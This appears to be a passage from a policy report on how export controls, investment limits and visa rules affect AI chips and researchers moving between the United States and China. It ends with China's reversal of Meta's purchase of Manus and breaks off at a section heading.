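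Gerald Yin, who founded AMEC after working at Intel, Lam Research and Applied Materials, changed nationality. AMEC's annual reports used to list Yin as American, but the one published in April 2025 listed Yin as Chinese. Changing nationality can be expensive, because giving up American citizenship can trigger an exit tax. It is also open only to people who can get another passport and are willing to lose the American one. The evidence on other people consists mostly of news reports about particular companies, so it is unclear how many resigned or changed nationality.

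The companies kept growing after the rule took effect. Between 2022 and 2024 Naura's revenue rose from 14.7 to 29.8 billion yuan and AMEC's from 4.7 to 9.1 billion. They lost some of their American staff to the controls, but they also gained customers, because Chinese factories that could no longer rely on American machines had to buy more Chinese ones. Revenue doesn't measure the quality of their machines, which might have been better if the Americans had stayed.

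Chinese companies could also hire people the rule did not cover. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype of the machine needed to make the most advanced chips. Only ASML sells these machines, and Dutch rules keep them out of China. Recruits received signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The prototype had not yet made a working chip, but the case shows that a rule based on nationality is limited when people from several countries have the scarce knowledge.

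A similar rule for AI researchers would not bind a foreigner on a temporary American visa once that person had left the country.

### Sharing knowledge inside the United States

Under the deemed export rule, sharing restricted technology with a foreign colleague in the United States can count as an export, even in conversation. A chip design company may need a licence before an engineer with Chinese citizenship opens a restricted design file in California, because the law treats that as an export to China. Published information is exempt, as is most basic research that scientists intend to publish, so universities are largely free to teach and work with foreign students.

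According to Steptoe's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*, the licence requirements introduced in October 2022 do not apply to sharing technology with Chinese citizens outside China, provided the technology does not go there. A Chinese engineer could therefore work in the United States on a chip that the employer could not sell to China. If BIS had decided to require licences in such cases, the rules could have shut Chinese engineers out of much of the American chip industry.

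That choice leaves a risk that the engineer will later go home with what they have learned. Taking a restricted file to China would still be an illegal export, but border officials cannot check what someone remembers. A stricter rule would have carried a different risk, since an engineer whose employer cannot get a licence has a strong reason to leave straight away. For a country that wants to keep know-how from a rival, driving out the people who have it may be worse.

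### Renting the chips instead

Until November 2026, American law treated selling a chip to a Chinese company as an export but renting one out over the internet as a service. Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best chips even through foreign subsidiaries, because BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) had extended the licence requirement to companies with Chinese parents. But a Malaysian or American company could buy the chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to those subsidiaries.

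*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several such deals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in South-East Asia. Many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years, so they have in effect helped to finance data centres they do not own, including many in Johor. *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Chinese developers had also begun negotiating to rent Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, in South-East Asia and the Middle East.

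ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates where Chinese companies get their computing power. It measures this in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022.

| Source | Central estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
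| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |

On these figures, renting gave Chinese companies 56 per cent more computing power than they had at home. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the rented amount at about 670,000 H100-equivalents if press reports are accurate. King calculates that this would still add more than 60 per cent, because King's estimate of what China owns is smaller. King's upper limit is 9 million, all the capacity that might be for rent anywhere. Cloud companies do not publish their customers' nationality, so the range is unlikely to narrow soon.

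The rented chips are probably more useful for training large models than ChinaTalk suggests. It doubts their value because of the delay in sending data between China and foreign data centres, but the chips in a training run exchange results with each other inside the data centre, and only instructions, training data and the finished model have to cross the border. Tan's account of Alibaba and ByteDance also suggests that distance has not stopped them. China's restrictions on sending personal data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

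ChinaTalk estimates that smuggling is a smaller channel than renting, but the ranking is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025.

### Changes in the rules, 2022 to 2026

Companies adapted to each version of the chip controls, and BIS then revised them.

| Date | American rule | Response |
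|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence for chips above thresholds for computing power and connection speed | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Stricter threshold for computing power | Nvidia sold China the H20, a much weaker chip |
| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 | Sales stopped and smuggling grew |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | China restricted imports of the H20 |
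| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval for the stronger H200 | China's reaction was lukewarm |

BIS had expected slower connections between chips to hold back the training of large models. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS misjudged how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

The Biden administration's last major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have limited where American companies put their computing power. It would have left 18 close allies almost unrestricted and capped chip imports by most other countries. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the cap at roughly 50,000 H100 chips per country between 2025 and 2027, which could double for a country that adopted American controls. Large American cloud companies could have exceeded the cap with BIS approval if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States,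 no more than a quarter outside the United States and those allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any one non-allied country, such as Malaysia.

This was an unusually direct attempt to keep compute in one country, and it depended on the supply of chips. The companies could not avoid the rule by building abroad with other hardware, because nothing comparable was available in quantity. But industry and foreign governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and wanted foreign buyers to use American technology.

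The administration has been less consistent about China. In September 2025 it extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any subsidiary in which they owned at least half. China responded with sweeping limits on rare earth exports, and in November the two governments suspended both measures for a year. The administration later approved H200 sales with a limit per customer, reportedly 75,000 chips, but King notes that the same customer could rent any number of better chips.

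The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, as Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, reports. It would let BIS treat remote use of chips as an export, but it was still not law in early December. BIS acted first, using its existing power over the chips themselves. Its rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows that they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main terms:

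- The threshold equals about 760 H100 chips, and data centres that work together as one count as a single site.
- Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, except for buyers with an American parent company.

The rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

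The threshold is low, about a seventh the size of INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia. Keeping King's 670,000 H100-equivalents below it would mean splitting them among nearly 900 unconnected sites. That might suit a company answering users' questions, but it would rule out training a frontier model. Tan warns, however, that customers can hide behind shell companies or spread a job across several providers, and that BIS is already short of staff.

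Suppliers responded before the deadline. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a newsletter from the research firm SemiAnalysis, cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four South-East Asian countries, and that banks put loans for related projects on hold. Some data centre owners with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that the rule had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business in just over two weeks (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Some of the chips involved will probably go to other customers, so the figure does not measure lost computing power.

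The new rule applies to exports, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. If Chinese customers moved from Johor to Texas, the rule would have shifted some leakage back to American territory. Tan thinks some Chinese companies probably rent computing power in the United States already, but that most prefer data centres elsewhere because the American government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

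### American money in Chinese AI

The United States also limits investment in Chinese AI. A Treasury rule that took effect on 2 January 2025 applies to American citizens, residents and companies wherever they are, and to foreign companies they control. It bans investment in Chinese companies that develop AI systems for military or mass surveillance use, or that train any system with more than 10^25 operations. Investors in companies training systems with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations must notify the Treasury within 30 days. The rule exempts shares traded on a stock exchange and some passive stakes in investment funds.

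In December 2025 Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis in the annual defence law. The law adds supercomputing and hypersonic weapons to the technologies covered, extends the restrictions to Russia, Iran and several other countries, and gives the Treasury until March 2027 to write the new rules.

American investors were once important to Chinese AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that they took part in 17 per cent of investment deals in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. Those deals were worth $40.2 billion, or 37 per cent of the total, although the sum includes money from the other investors involved.

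Most American venture investment in China had ended before the 2025 rule. It fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, and was only $1.2 billion in roughly the first seven months of 2023, according to PitchBook data that Reuters published in August 2023. At that pace, the 2023 total would have been about $2 billion, 94 per cent less than in 2021. If the rule had then stopped all remaining investment, it would account for only about 6 per cent of the total fall.

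Other causes also contributed. The Chinese government had cracked down on the country's technology companies, it had become harder to list them in New York, and venture investment fell worldwide in 2022 as interest rates rose. Investors may also have anticipated the restrictions, which Congress had debated since 2021, much as uncertainty appears to have discouraged stem cell scientists before Bush announced his policy. In June 2023, the American firm Sequoia announced that its Chinese business would become a separate company, HongShan. The rule does not bind an independent Chinese fund as it would an American company, but it still covers the fund's American investors.

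Chinese AI companies found other funding. DeepSeek's came from a Chinese hedge fund with the same founder, and Alibaba invested in Moonshot. The rule's direct financial effect is therefore probably small. But President Biden's 2023 order, which led to the rule, was also meant to deny Chinese companies the contacts, management advice and reputation that come with American investors, all of which are harder to replace or measure than money.

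### Have the controls delayed Chinese AI?

The high price of smuggled chips is the clearest sign that the controls limit China's supply. Epoch AI notes that these chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would not pay if they could get enough chips in other ways. Managers at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have spoken publicly of shortages, according to Feith, and Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports the same problem based on visits to several leading Chinese AI companies. Managers have some reason to exaggerate, since a shortage excuses slow progress and may attract state support, but they would have no reason to pay smugglers' prices just to make a shortage look real.

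Chinese chips remain much weaker than American ones. Feith reports that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Controls on equipment and memory explain much of this gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* concludes that these controls restrict Huawei's main ways of increasing output, and that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia by 2028 without foreign memory chips.

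The opposing argument is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Before 2022 a Chinese AI company had little reason to choose a Huawei chip over a better one from Nvidia. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that China's SMIC had made despite the controls. Chinese companies' own chips now provide almost a third of the computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate. Yet Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of that share, and the processors TSMC made would in principle have been enough for every Huawei chip in the count. Some of the apparent substitution was therefore leakage from Taiwan. China had also been subsidising its chip industry since 2014, so the controls sped up an existing policy.

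The quality of Chinese models is a poor guide to how the controls have affected China's supply of chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips in about two months. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought 116,000 of those chips, so the final training run used less than 2 per cent of them. A country can be very short of computing power and still have enough for a few strong models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. The shortage should have more effect on how many experiments its researchers can run and how many users its companies can serve. ByteDance and Alibaba also rent chips outside China, so their models do not show what they could have done with hardware in China alone.

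The controls have therefore probably delayed Chinese AI, but by less than the difference in chips suggests. Nobody can observe how strong Chinese models would have been without them. If BIS can enforce it, the remote access rule should provide a better test, because it would close the largest source in ChinaTalk's table.

The H20 episode suggests that lifting a control does not undo its effects. The United States stopped sales of the chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, but by then the Chinese government wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and restricted imports itself. Chinese chipmakers kept customers they had gained while the H20 was unavailable. A government that imposes a control to gain time also weakens its hold on buyers over the next few years, because each interruption gives them another reason to pay for a substitute they had not previously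 wanted.

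## American visa limits and where researchers went

The United States uses visa rules to restrict who enters the country, as well as export controls to restrict what leaves it. American AI research depends heavily on foreigners. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that only 31 per cent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 had taken their first degree in the country, while 27 per cent had done so in China. The history of visa limits also shows how companies respond when they can't bring people where they want them.

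### How the H-1B works

The main visa for skilled workers is the H-1B, which lasts three years and can normally be renewed once. An employer has to petition for it, offer a job that requires a degree and pay at least the going wage. Someone who loses the job normally has 60 days to find another sponsor, change to another visa or leave. A ban on a type of AI research would therefore push out foreigners on these visas much faster than citizens.

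The United States issues 65,000 new H-1B visas a year and another 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). The extra 20,000 are for graduates of American universities. The cap does not apply to jobs at universities and non-profit research organisations.

Companies want far more visas than the cap allows, so the government holds a lottery each spring. For the 2026 fiscal year it picked about 120,000 of 344,000 eligible entries, or 35 per cent, which exceeded the cap because some employers would not follow up. Foreign graduates in science and engineering have been able to work for up to three years after an American degree, which usually gives them three attempts. At the 2026 rate, their chance of winning at least once was 1 − 0.65³, or about 73 per cent, so more than a quarter would have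 lost all three times by chance.

Since February 2026 the H-1B lottery has favoured well-paid jobs. Candidates in the highest of four wage bands get four entries each, while those in the lowest get one. The Department of Homeland Security expected this to raise the chance of selection to 61 per cent in the top band and cut it to 15 per cent in the bottom one. AI companies pay well enough for their candidates to benefit. The most accomplished researchers can also avoid the lottery with an O-1 visa, which has no cap but requires evidence of "extraordinary ability". Visa limits therefore mostly affect AI researchers at the start of their careers, before they have a record to show.

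### The $100,000 fee

On 19 September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition, up from a few thousand dollars. The White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025) says the fee applied to petitions filed after 21 September, including those from the 2026 lottery.

Employers did not have to pay the fee to extend the visas of existing staff, according to the University of Hawaii at Manoa's *Presidential Proclamation* (2025). The order also let the government exempt a person, a company or an entire industry in the national interest, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee*. In October 2025 the immigration service added that the fee did not apply to people already in the United States who switched to an H-1B without leaving. This exempted most foreign students who went from an American university to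 an American AI company.

The fee weighs more heavily on lower-paid recruits from abroad. Spread over three years, it comes to about $33,000 a year, which is a third of a $100,000 engineer's salary but about 3 per cent of a $1 million AI researcher's. If the researcher bore the whole cost, the elasticity of about 1 for foreign inventors would imply that about 3 per cent fewer such researchers would come. Large IT outsourcing firms, which pay much less, reportedly cut their registrations by 92 per cent, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026). Universities also pay less than AI companies, and the fee applied to them even though they are outside the cap.

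Courts have disagreed about whether the fee is legal. A federal judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025. On 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston struck it down in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). He held that it was a tax Congress had never authorised. An appeals court refused in July to suspend his ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026).

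The Department of Homeland Security then proposed a fee of $103,265 through the ordinary rulemaking process, with public comments due by 24 September (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee*). On 18 September Trump also extended the original fee to September 2027 (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*), although the Boston ruling still blocked it. About two weeks later a second federal judge, in California, ruled against the fee (Ramesh, 2026, *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*). The judge found that the agencies had broken the rules for making regulations (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*).

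An employer planning to hire from abroad in 2027 can't be sure what the visa fee will be. That uncertainty may discourage hiring even if the courts eventually reject the fee, just as American stem cell research suffered in 2001 while scientists waited to learn what the rules would be.

### Hiring abroad instead

Britta Glennon, an economist at the Wharton School, studied what American multinationals did when they could not get enough H-1B visas. Her study, which *Management Science* published in 2024, combined visa records with the Commerce Department's data on the companies' foreign subsidiaries. She made two comparisons:

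- In 2004 the annual cap dropped from 195,000 to 65,000. Glennon compared companies that had relied heavily on the visas with companies that had not, before and after the change.
- In 2007 and 2008 employers used up the year's supply within days, and the government held lotteries. Luck therefore helped to determine how many visas each company received.

Both comparisons showed that companies short of visas employed more people abroad and opened offices in more countries. On average they added about 0.4 jobs abroad for every visa refused, while the companies with the most international operations added about 0.9. Research-intensive companies responded most strongly.

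The jobs went mainly to India, China and Canada. Most H-1B workers come from India and China, so companies could hire similar people there. Canada had easier visas and was close to American head offices. In 2007 Microsoft announced a development centre near Vancouver, a few hours' drive from its headquarters, partly to employ people it could not bring to the United States.

If each refused visa means one fewer job in the United States, Glennon's results imply a leakage rate of 40 per cent on average and 90 per cent for the most international companies. Total leakage may have been higher, since she counted only jobs within the same company and a rejected worker could also join a foreign rival. But a job at a subsidiary may differ from the one the company first wanted to fill, so the same work may not always have continued.

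Studies of visa lotteries suggest that a refused visa matters less to a typical employer. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen studied the lotteries the government held for the 2006 and 2007 fiscal years among petitions that arrived on the day the cap was reached. They found that companies that won an extra visa did not file noticeably more patents. Those companies' total employment rose by less than one person per visa, which means that some visa holders took the place of other workers.

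A later study by Parag Mahajan and colleagues used the much larger 2007 lottery and found that winning companies grew, were more likely to survive, and did not employ fewer American graduates overall. One possible reason for the difference is that the earlier lotteries included only employers that applied on the last day.

These findings are compatible with Glennon's. Doran and colleagues studied mostly small companies and measured what happened inside the United States. A small company that loses an H-1B lottery can hire someone else locally, while a multinational can put the person it wanted in a foreign office. Frontier AI companies are more like the multinationals Glennon studied, and several already have research offices in London and other foreign cities. But Glennon's data come from a period when H-1B workers were mostly programmers and engineers, few of whom were as hard to replace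 as a leading AI researcher.

### Counting the AI researchers who move

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89 per cent between 2017 and 2025, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. However, the figures behind this claim are for net flow (arrivals minus departures). Net flow to the United States peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and dropped to 26.0 in 2025. These are 12-month averages, probably of monthly totals, which would make the net gain about 3,900 people in 2022 and 310 in 2025.

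If the headline percentages come from the same data, the net flow was about 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024. That would mean the flow was higher in 2022 than in 2017 and the decline is more recent than the headline suggests.

Net flow can also fall much more sharply than arrivals. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive and 675 leave in one year, and 850 arrive and 824 leave in another. Arrivals fall by 15 per cent, but net flow falls by 92 per cent, from 325 to 26.

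The figures come from Zeki, a company that tracks 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to AI research, data or models. According to Stanford HAI, Zeki works out where they live from career information they have put online. If someone has not updated their record, Zeki assumes they still live in the same place. People often update their profiles months after moving, so the latest year is likely to be missing some arrivals and departures. Averaging over 12 months smooths the figures but cannot add unreported moves.

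Other countries gained little of what the United States lost. In 2025 Britain had the next largest net inflow, at 5.2, followed by Saudi Arabia at 3.1. Net gains outside the United States added up to about 16, compared with a fall of nearly 300 in the American figure since 2022. India's net loss shrank to 16.9, and the scale of the index's chart suggests it was once in the hundreds. Most of the researchers who would have come to the United States therefore seem to have stayed at home, unless they have moved and not yet updated their profiles.

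The consulting firm BCG found in *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) that 315,000 people with AI skills moved between countries in 2025, 12 per cent fewer than in 2024. The United States remained the leading destination, though AI was the only category of talent in which it did not widen its lead. If its share of these moves was roughly stable, arrivals there fell by about 12 per cent.

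The sources differ mainly because they count different people.

| Measure | Who it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, with Zeki data | People who have produced AI research, data or models | American net inflow of 26.0 in 2025, down from 324.6 in 2022 |
| Stanford HAI, with LinkedIn data | Members with two AI engineering skills or experience in an AI job | American net inflow of 1.07 people per 10,000 members |
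| BCG, AI talent | Graduates with at least one AI skill, such as data science | Moves worldwide down 12 per cent in 2025 |
| BCG, research talent | People with doctorates in any subject | Moves worldwide down 19 per cent, with a larger American share |

LinkedIn has more than 200 million American members, so its figure implies a net gain of over 20,000 people, dozens of times what Zeki's data imply. Zeki's group is closer to the researchers who matter for frontier AI, but it is small, and Zeki is most likely to miss recent moves. BCG tries to exclude people who only use AI tools, but a single skill such as data science is enough to qualify, so its group probably includes many people who would never train a large model. The safest conclusion is that fewer AI researchers came to the United States in 2025 and that the country still gained more than it lost, though the size of the fall is unclear.

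### Why most researchers stay while fewer arrive

Sheehan and Zhuang started with 675 researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019, a top AI conference, and tracked the 100 who had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were elsewhere.

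Losing 13 per cent of a group in six years is about 2.3 per cent a year. With only 100 people in the sample, the true share who stayed could plausibly be between 79 and 92 per cent. The study also covers only people who were already successful in 2019, so it is weak evidence about students who arrived later and found it harder to get visas.

The ten who went to China had an outsized effect. Two founded companies, two took senior roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3.

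A country can retain nearly all its foreign researchers while arrivals fall steeply, because retention covers only the people already there. Suppose a country has 100,000 foreign researchers, loses 2.3 per cent of them each year and normally gains 5,000. If arrivals drop by 80 per cent to 1,000, the country still keeps 97.7 per cent of its researchers every year. After one year it has 98,700 instead of 102,700, a difference few people would notice. After ten years it has about 88,000 instead of 124,000.

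People who have settled also have more reasons to stay, such as permanent residence, a house, children at school and colleagues they work well with. Prospective doctoral students don't have these ties yet. Robert Flynn, Glennon and two colleagues found that between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16 per cent less likely to start a doctorate in the United States, but those who did so became only 4 per cent less likely to stay after graduating. Those who chose not to come or stay became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries.

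Sheehan and Zhuang report that American institutions' share of the top researchers at NeurIPS fell from 59 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022, while the Chinese share rose from 11 to 28 per cent. American visa policy explains only part of this shift. China was also training far more AI researchers, its companies offered better jobs than before, and the pandemic closed borders. More recently, China has required some AI staff to get approval before travelling abroad.

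### The China Initiative

American policy can also drive away people who already have visas or citizenship. In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prosecute espionage and trade secret theft meant to benefit China. Many of its cases against academics instead concerned a failure to tell the government about Chinese jobs or funding. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review examined 77 of the programme's cases and found that only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

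Several of the academic cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative the next month, acknowledging that the programme had contributed to a perception of bias.

*Caught in the Crossfire*, published by Yu Xie and colleagues in *PNAS* in 2023, measured the effects of the China Initiative, which began in 2018. It used the affiliations on scientific papers to identify scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States and then left. Annual departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and were 75 per cent higher after the programme began than before. The share going to mainland China and Hong Kong grew from 48 to 67 per cent. Departures were already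 increasing before 2018, and Chinese universities were spending more on recruitment, so the programme cannot explain the whole rise.

The team also surveyed about 1,300 Chinese American academics between December 2021 and March 2022. It found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers, 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country and 45 per cent avoided applying for federal grants. But 89 per cent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. People who felt threatened were probably more likely to answer, and thinking about leaving is much easier than leaving. Researchers who avoided grants may have set science back more than those who left, as happened when young scientists avoided stem cell research.

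The leading AI researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's group lived through the same programme of prosecutions over undisclosed Chinese funding, and most of them stayed. Many had moved from universities to companies by 2025. Company researchers do not depend on federal grants, so the prosecutions threatened them less. A rule that gave the government a reason to investigate AI companies' staff would remove much of that protection. Strict enforcement of the deemed export rules against those staff could create the same fear.

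### What other countries offer

Several governments have tried to recruit the people whom American policy discourages.

Canada has made the most direct offer. In July 2023 it opened 10,000 three-year work permits to people with American H-1B visas, and applicants took all the places within two days. A permit costs little and lets its holder wait before deciding whether to move, so the quick uptake is better evidence of how insecure H-1B workers felt than of how many would settle in Canada. In November 2025 the Canadian government promised an accelerated route for H-1B holders and C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers.

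In May 2025 the European Union announced Choose Europe, a €500 million programme to attract researchers between 2025 and 2027. The EU's main fellowship scheme for recent doctoral graduates received 17,058 applications that year, 65 per cent more than in 2024, although the applicants came from all over the world. Aix-Marseille University in France made a smaller offer aimed at American researchers and received 298 applications for about 20 places, so the number of jobs limited recruitment more than the number of willing people did.

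Britain set up a £54 million fund in June 2025 to bring in 60 to 80 researchers and their teams. Its Global Talent visa doesn't require an employer to sponsor the applicant. In 2025 the visa cost about £6,000 for five years, including the health charge. This is far less than the $100,000 American fee, but the researcher has to pay it unless an employer offers to.

China introduced the K visa in October 2025 for young foreigners with science and technology degrees. Applicants do not need an invitation from a Chinese employer, so they avoid the main obstacle in the American system. When the visa opened, the government had published few details of who would qualify, and many Chinese people objected online because youth unemployment was close to 19 per cent. The visa is unlikely to attract many people who can't work in Chinese, and Chinese citizens living abroad do not need it to return.

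The migration data do not yet show these offers attracting many AI researchers. BCG reports that Canada's and Britain's shares of highly skilled migrants have been shrinking for years, while the United Arab Emirates' share has been growing. In Zeki's data, Canada lost more AI researchers than it gained in 2025. Both sources end in December 2025, too early to show the full effect of offers made that year.

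### Why one country's restriction helps another

Even a country that changes nothing becomes more attractive when a rival tightens its rules. Suppose a researcher in India values a job in the United States at 100, one in Britain at 70 and staying at home at 40. Trying for the American job means turning down the British one, and failing to get a visa means staying at home. If *p* is the chance of getting the American visa, trying for it is worth

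100*p* + 40(1 − *p*)

Trying for the American job is worth more than the British offer of 70 only if the chance of a visa is better than one half. At the old lottery's 35 per cent, trying is worth 61, so the researcher goes to Britain. At the 61 per cent now expected for the best-paid jobs, it is worth about 77, so the researcher tries for the United States. If Britain then raised its offer to 80, the researcher would choose Britain.

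Agostina Brinatti and Xing Guo found that skilled immigration to Canada rose sharply after the United States began refusing more H-1B petitions in 2017, with larger increases among the nationalities most affected by the change. Canadian companies that were well placed to hire the newcomers expanded. Canada could accept them without passing a new law because its points system already admitted skilled people without an employer's sponsorship.

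The same reasoning applies to a country that restricts AI research while its allies do not. Researchers who lose attractive jobs at home become easier to recruit, so Britain or Canada could attract them with offers they would have turned down a year earlier. If the allies adopted the same restriction, their offers would become less attractive too, even if their visa policies did not change. A government planning such a restriction would therefore probably prevent more departures by reaching an agreement with the few countries researchers would most like to move to than by making it harder to leave.

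## Manus and China's controls on people leaving

The United States uses visas to limit who may come to work on AI, while China increasingly limits who may leave. The best-known case is Manus, an AI company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to be bought by Meta. In 2026 the Chinese authorities stopped two of its founders from leaving China and ordered the companies to undo the sale.

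### From China to Singapore and Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research and coding by operating a computer in the cloud. Xiao Hong founded the company behind it, Butterfly Effect, in China in 2022, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Xiao built products on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen, rather than training AI models. When the company released Manus in March 2025, demand was so high that people resold invitations for tens of thousands of yuan.

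At the end of April 2025, Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment that valued Manus at about $500 million. The US Treasury's limits on investment in Chinese AI had taken effect that January. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the department was looking into Benchmark's investment.

The company then came under pressure from both countries. Chinese regulators did not want large numbers of engineers to go abroad, while Benchmark wanted the company to close everything it had in China, according to *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期* (宋, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. For a time, managers could plan only two weeks ahead.

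Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in July 2025. It planned to take just over 40 of its roughly 120 employees in China and laid off most of the rest. Singapore limits the number of work passes, so the company had to decide who would get one. The founders and core engineers moved too, whereas American companies that used inversions moved only on paper. Being based in Singapore also made it easier to raise American money and buy Nvidia's chips.

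Meta approached Manus that December, while the company was raising money again. They signed about ten days after first contact, according to *Manus第二季，浪子回头* (高 and 宋, 2026), an article by the Chinese technology publication LatePost. Manus had just passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, eight months after its launch. On 29 December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion and that no Chinese ownership would remain.

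### The review and the buyback

On 8 January 2026 a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the government would check whether the sale complied with Chinese laws on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment.

In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both were based in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). They could still travel within the country and ran the company by video call.

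On 27 April the commission announced in one line that it was prohibiting the foreign acquisition of Manus and requiring the parties to withdraw from the deal. It gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta replied that the purchase had complied fully with the law.

The sale was hard to undo because Manus employees were already working for Meta and the former investors had received their money. The authorities gave the companies a preliminary deadline of several weeks and considered penalties if they could not fully reverse the deal, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Meta and Manus stopped sharing data, and Meta later told its staff not to use Manus for internal projects.

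A group of former investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent and the venture capital firms ZhenFund and HSG, bought Manus back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Benchmark, previously the largest shareholder, did not take part. Tencent took over Benchmark's stake and became the largest shareholder.

Manus resumed operating independently on 1 September under its three founders. It also deleted data that some users had generated since the day Meta announced the purchase. By early October the authorities had lifted the exit ban on Xiao, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026).

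### Why the Singapore headquarters did not protect Manus

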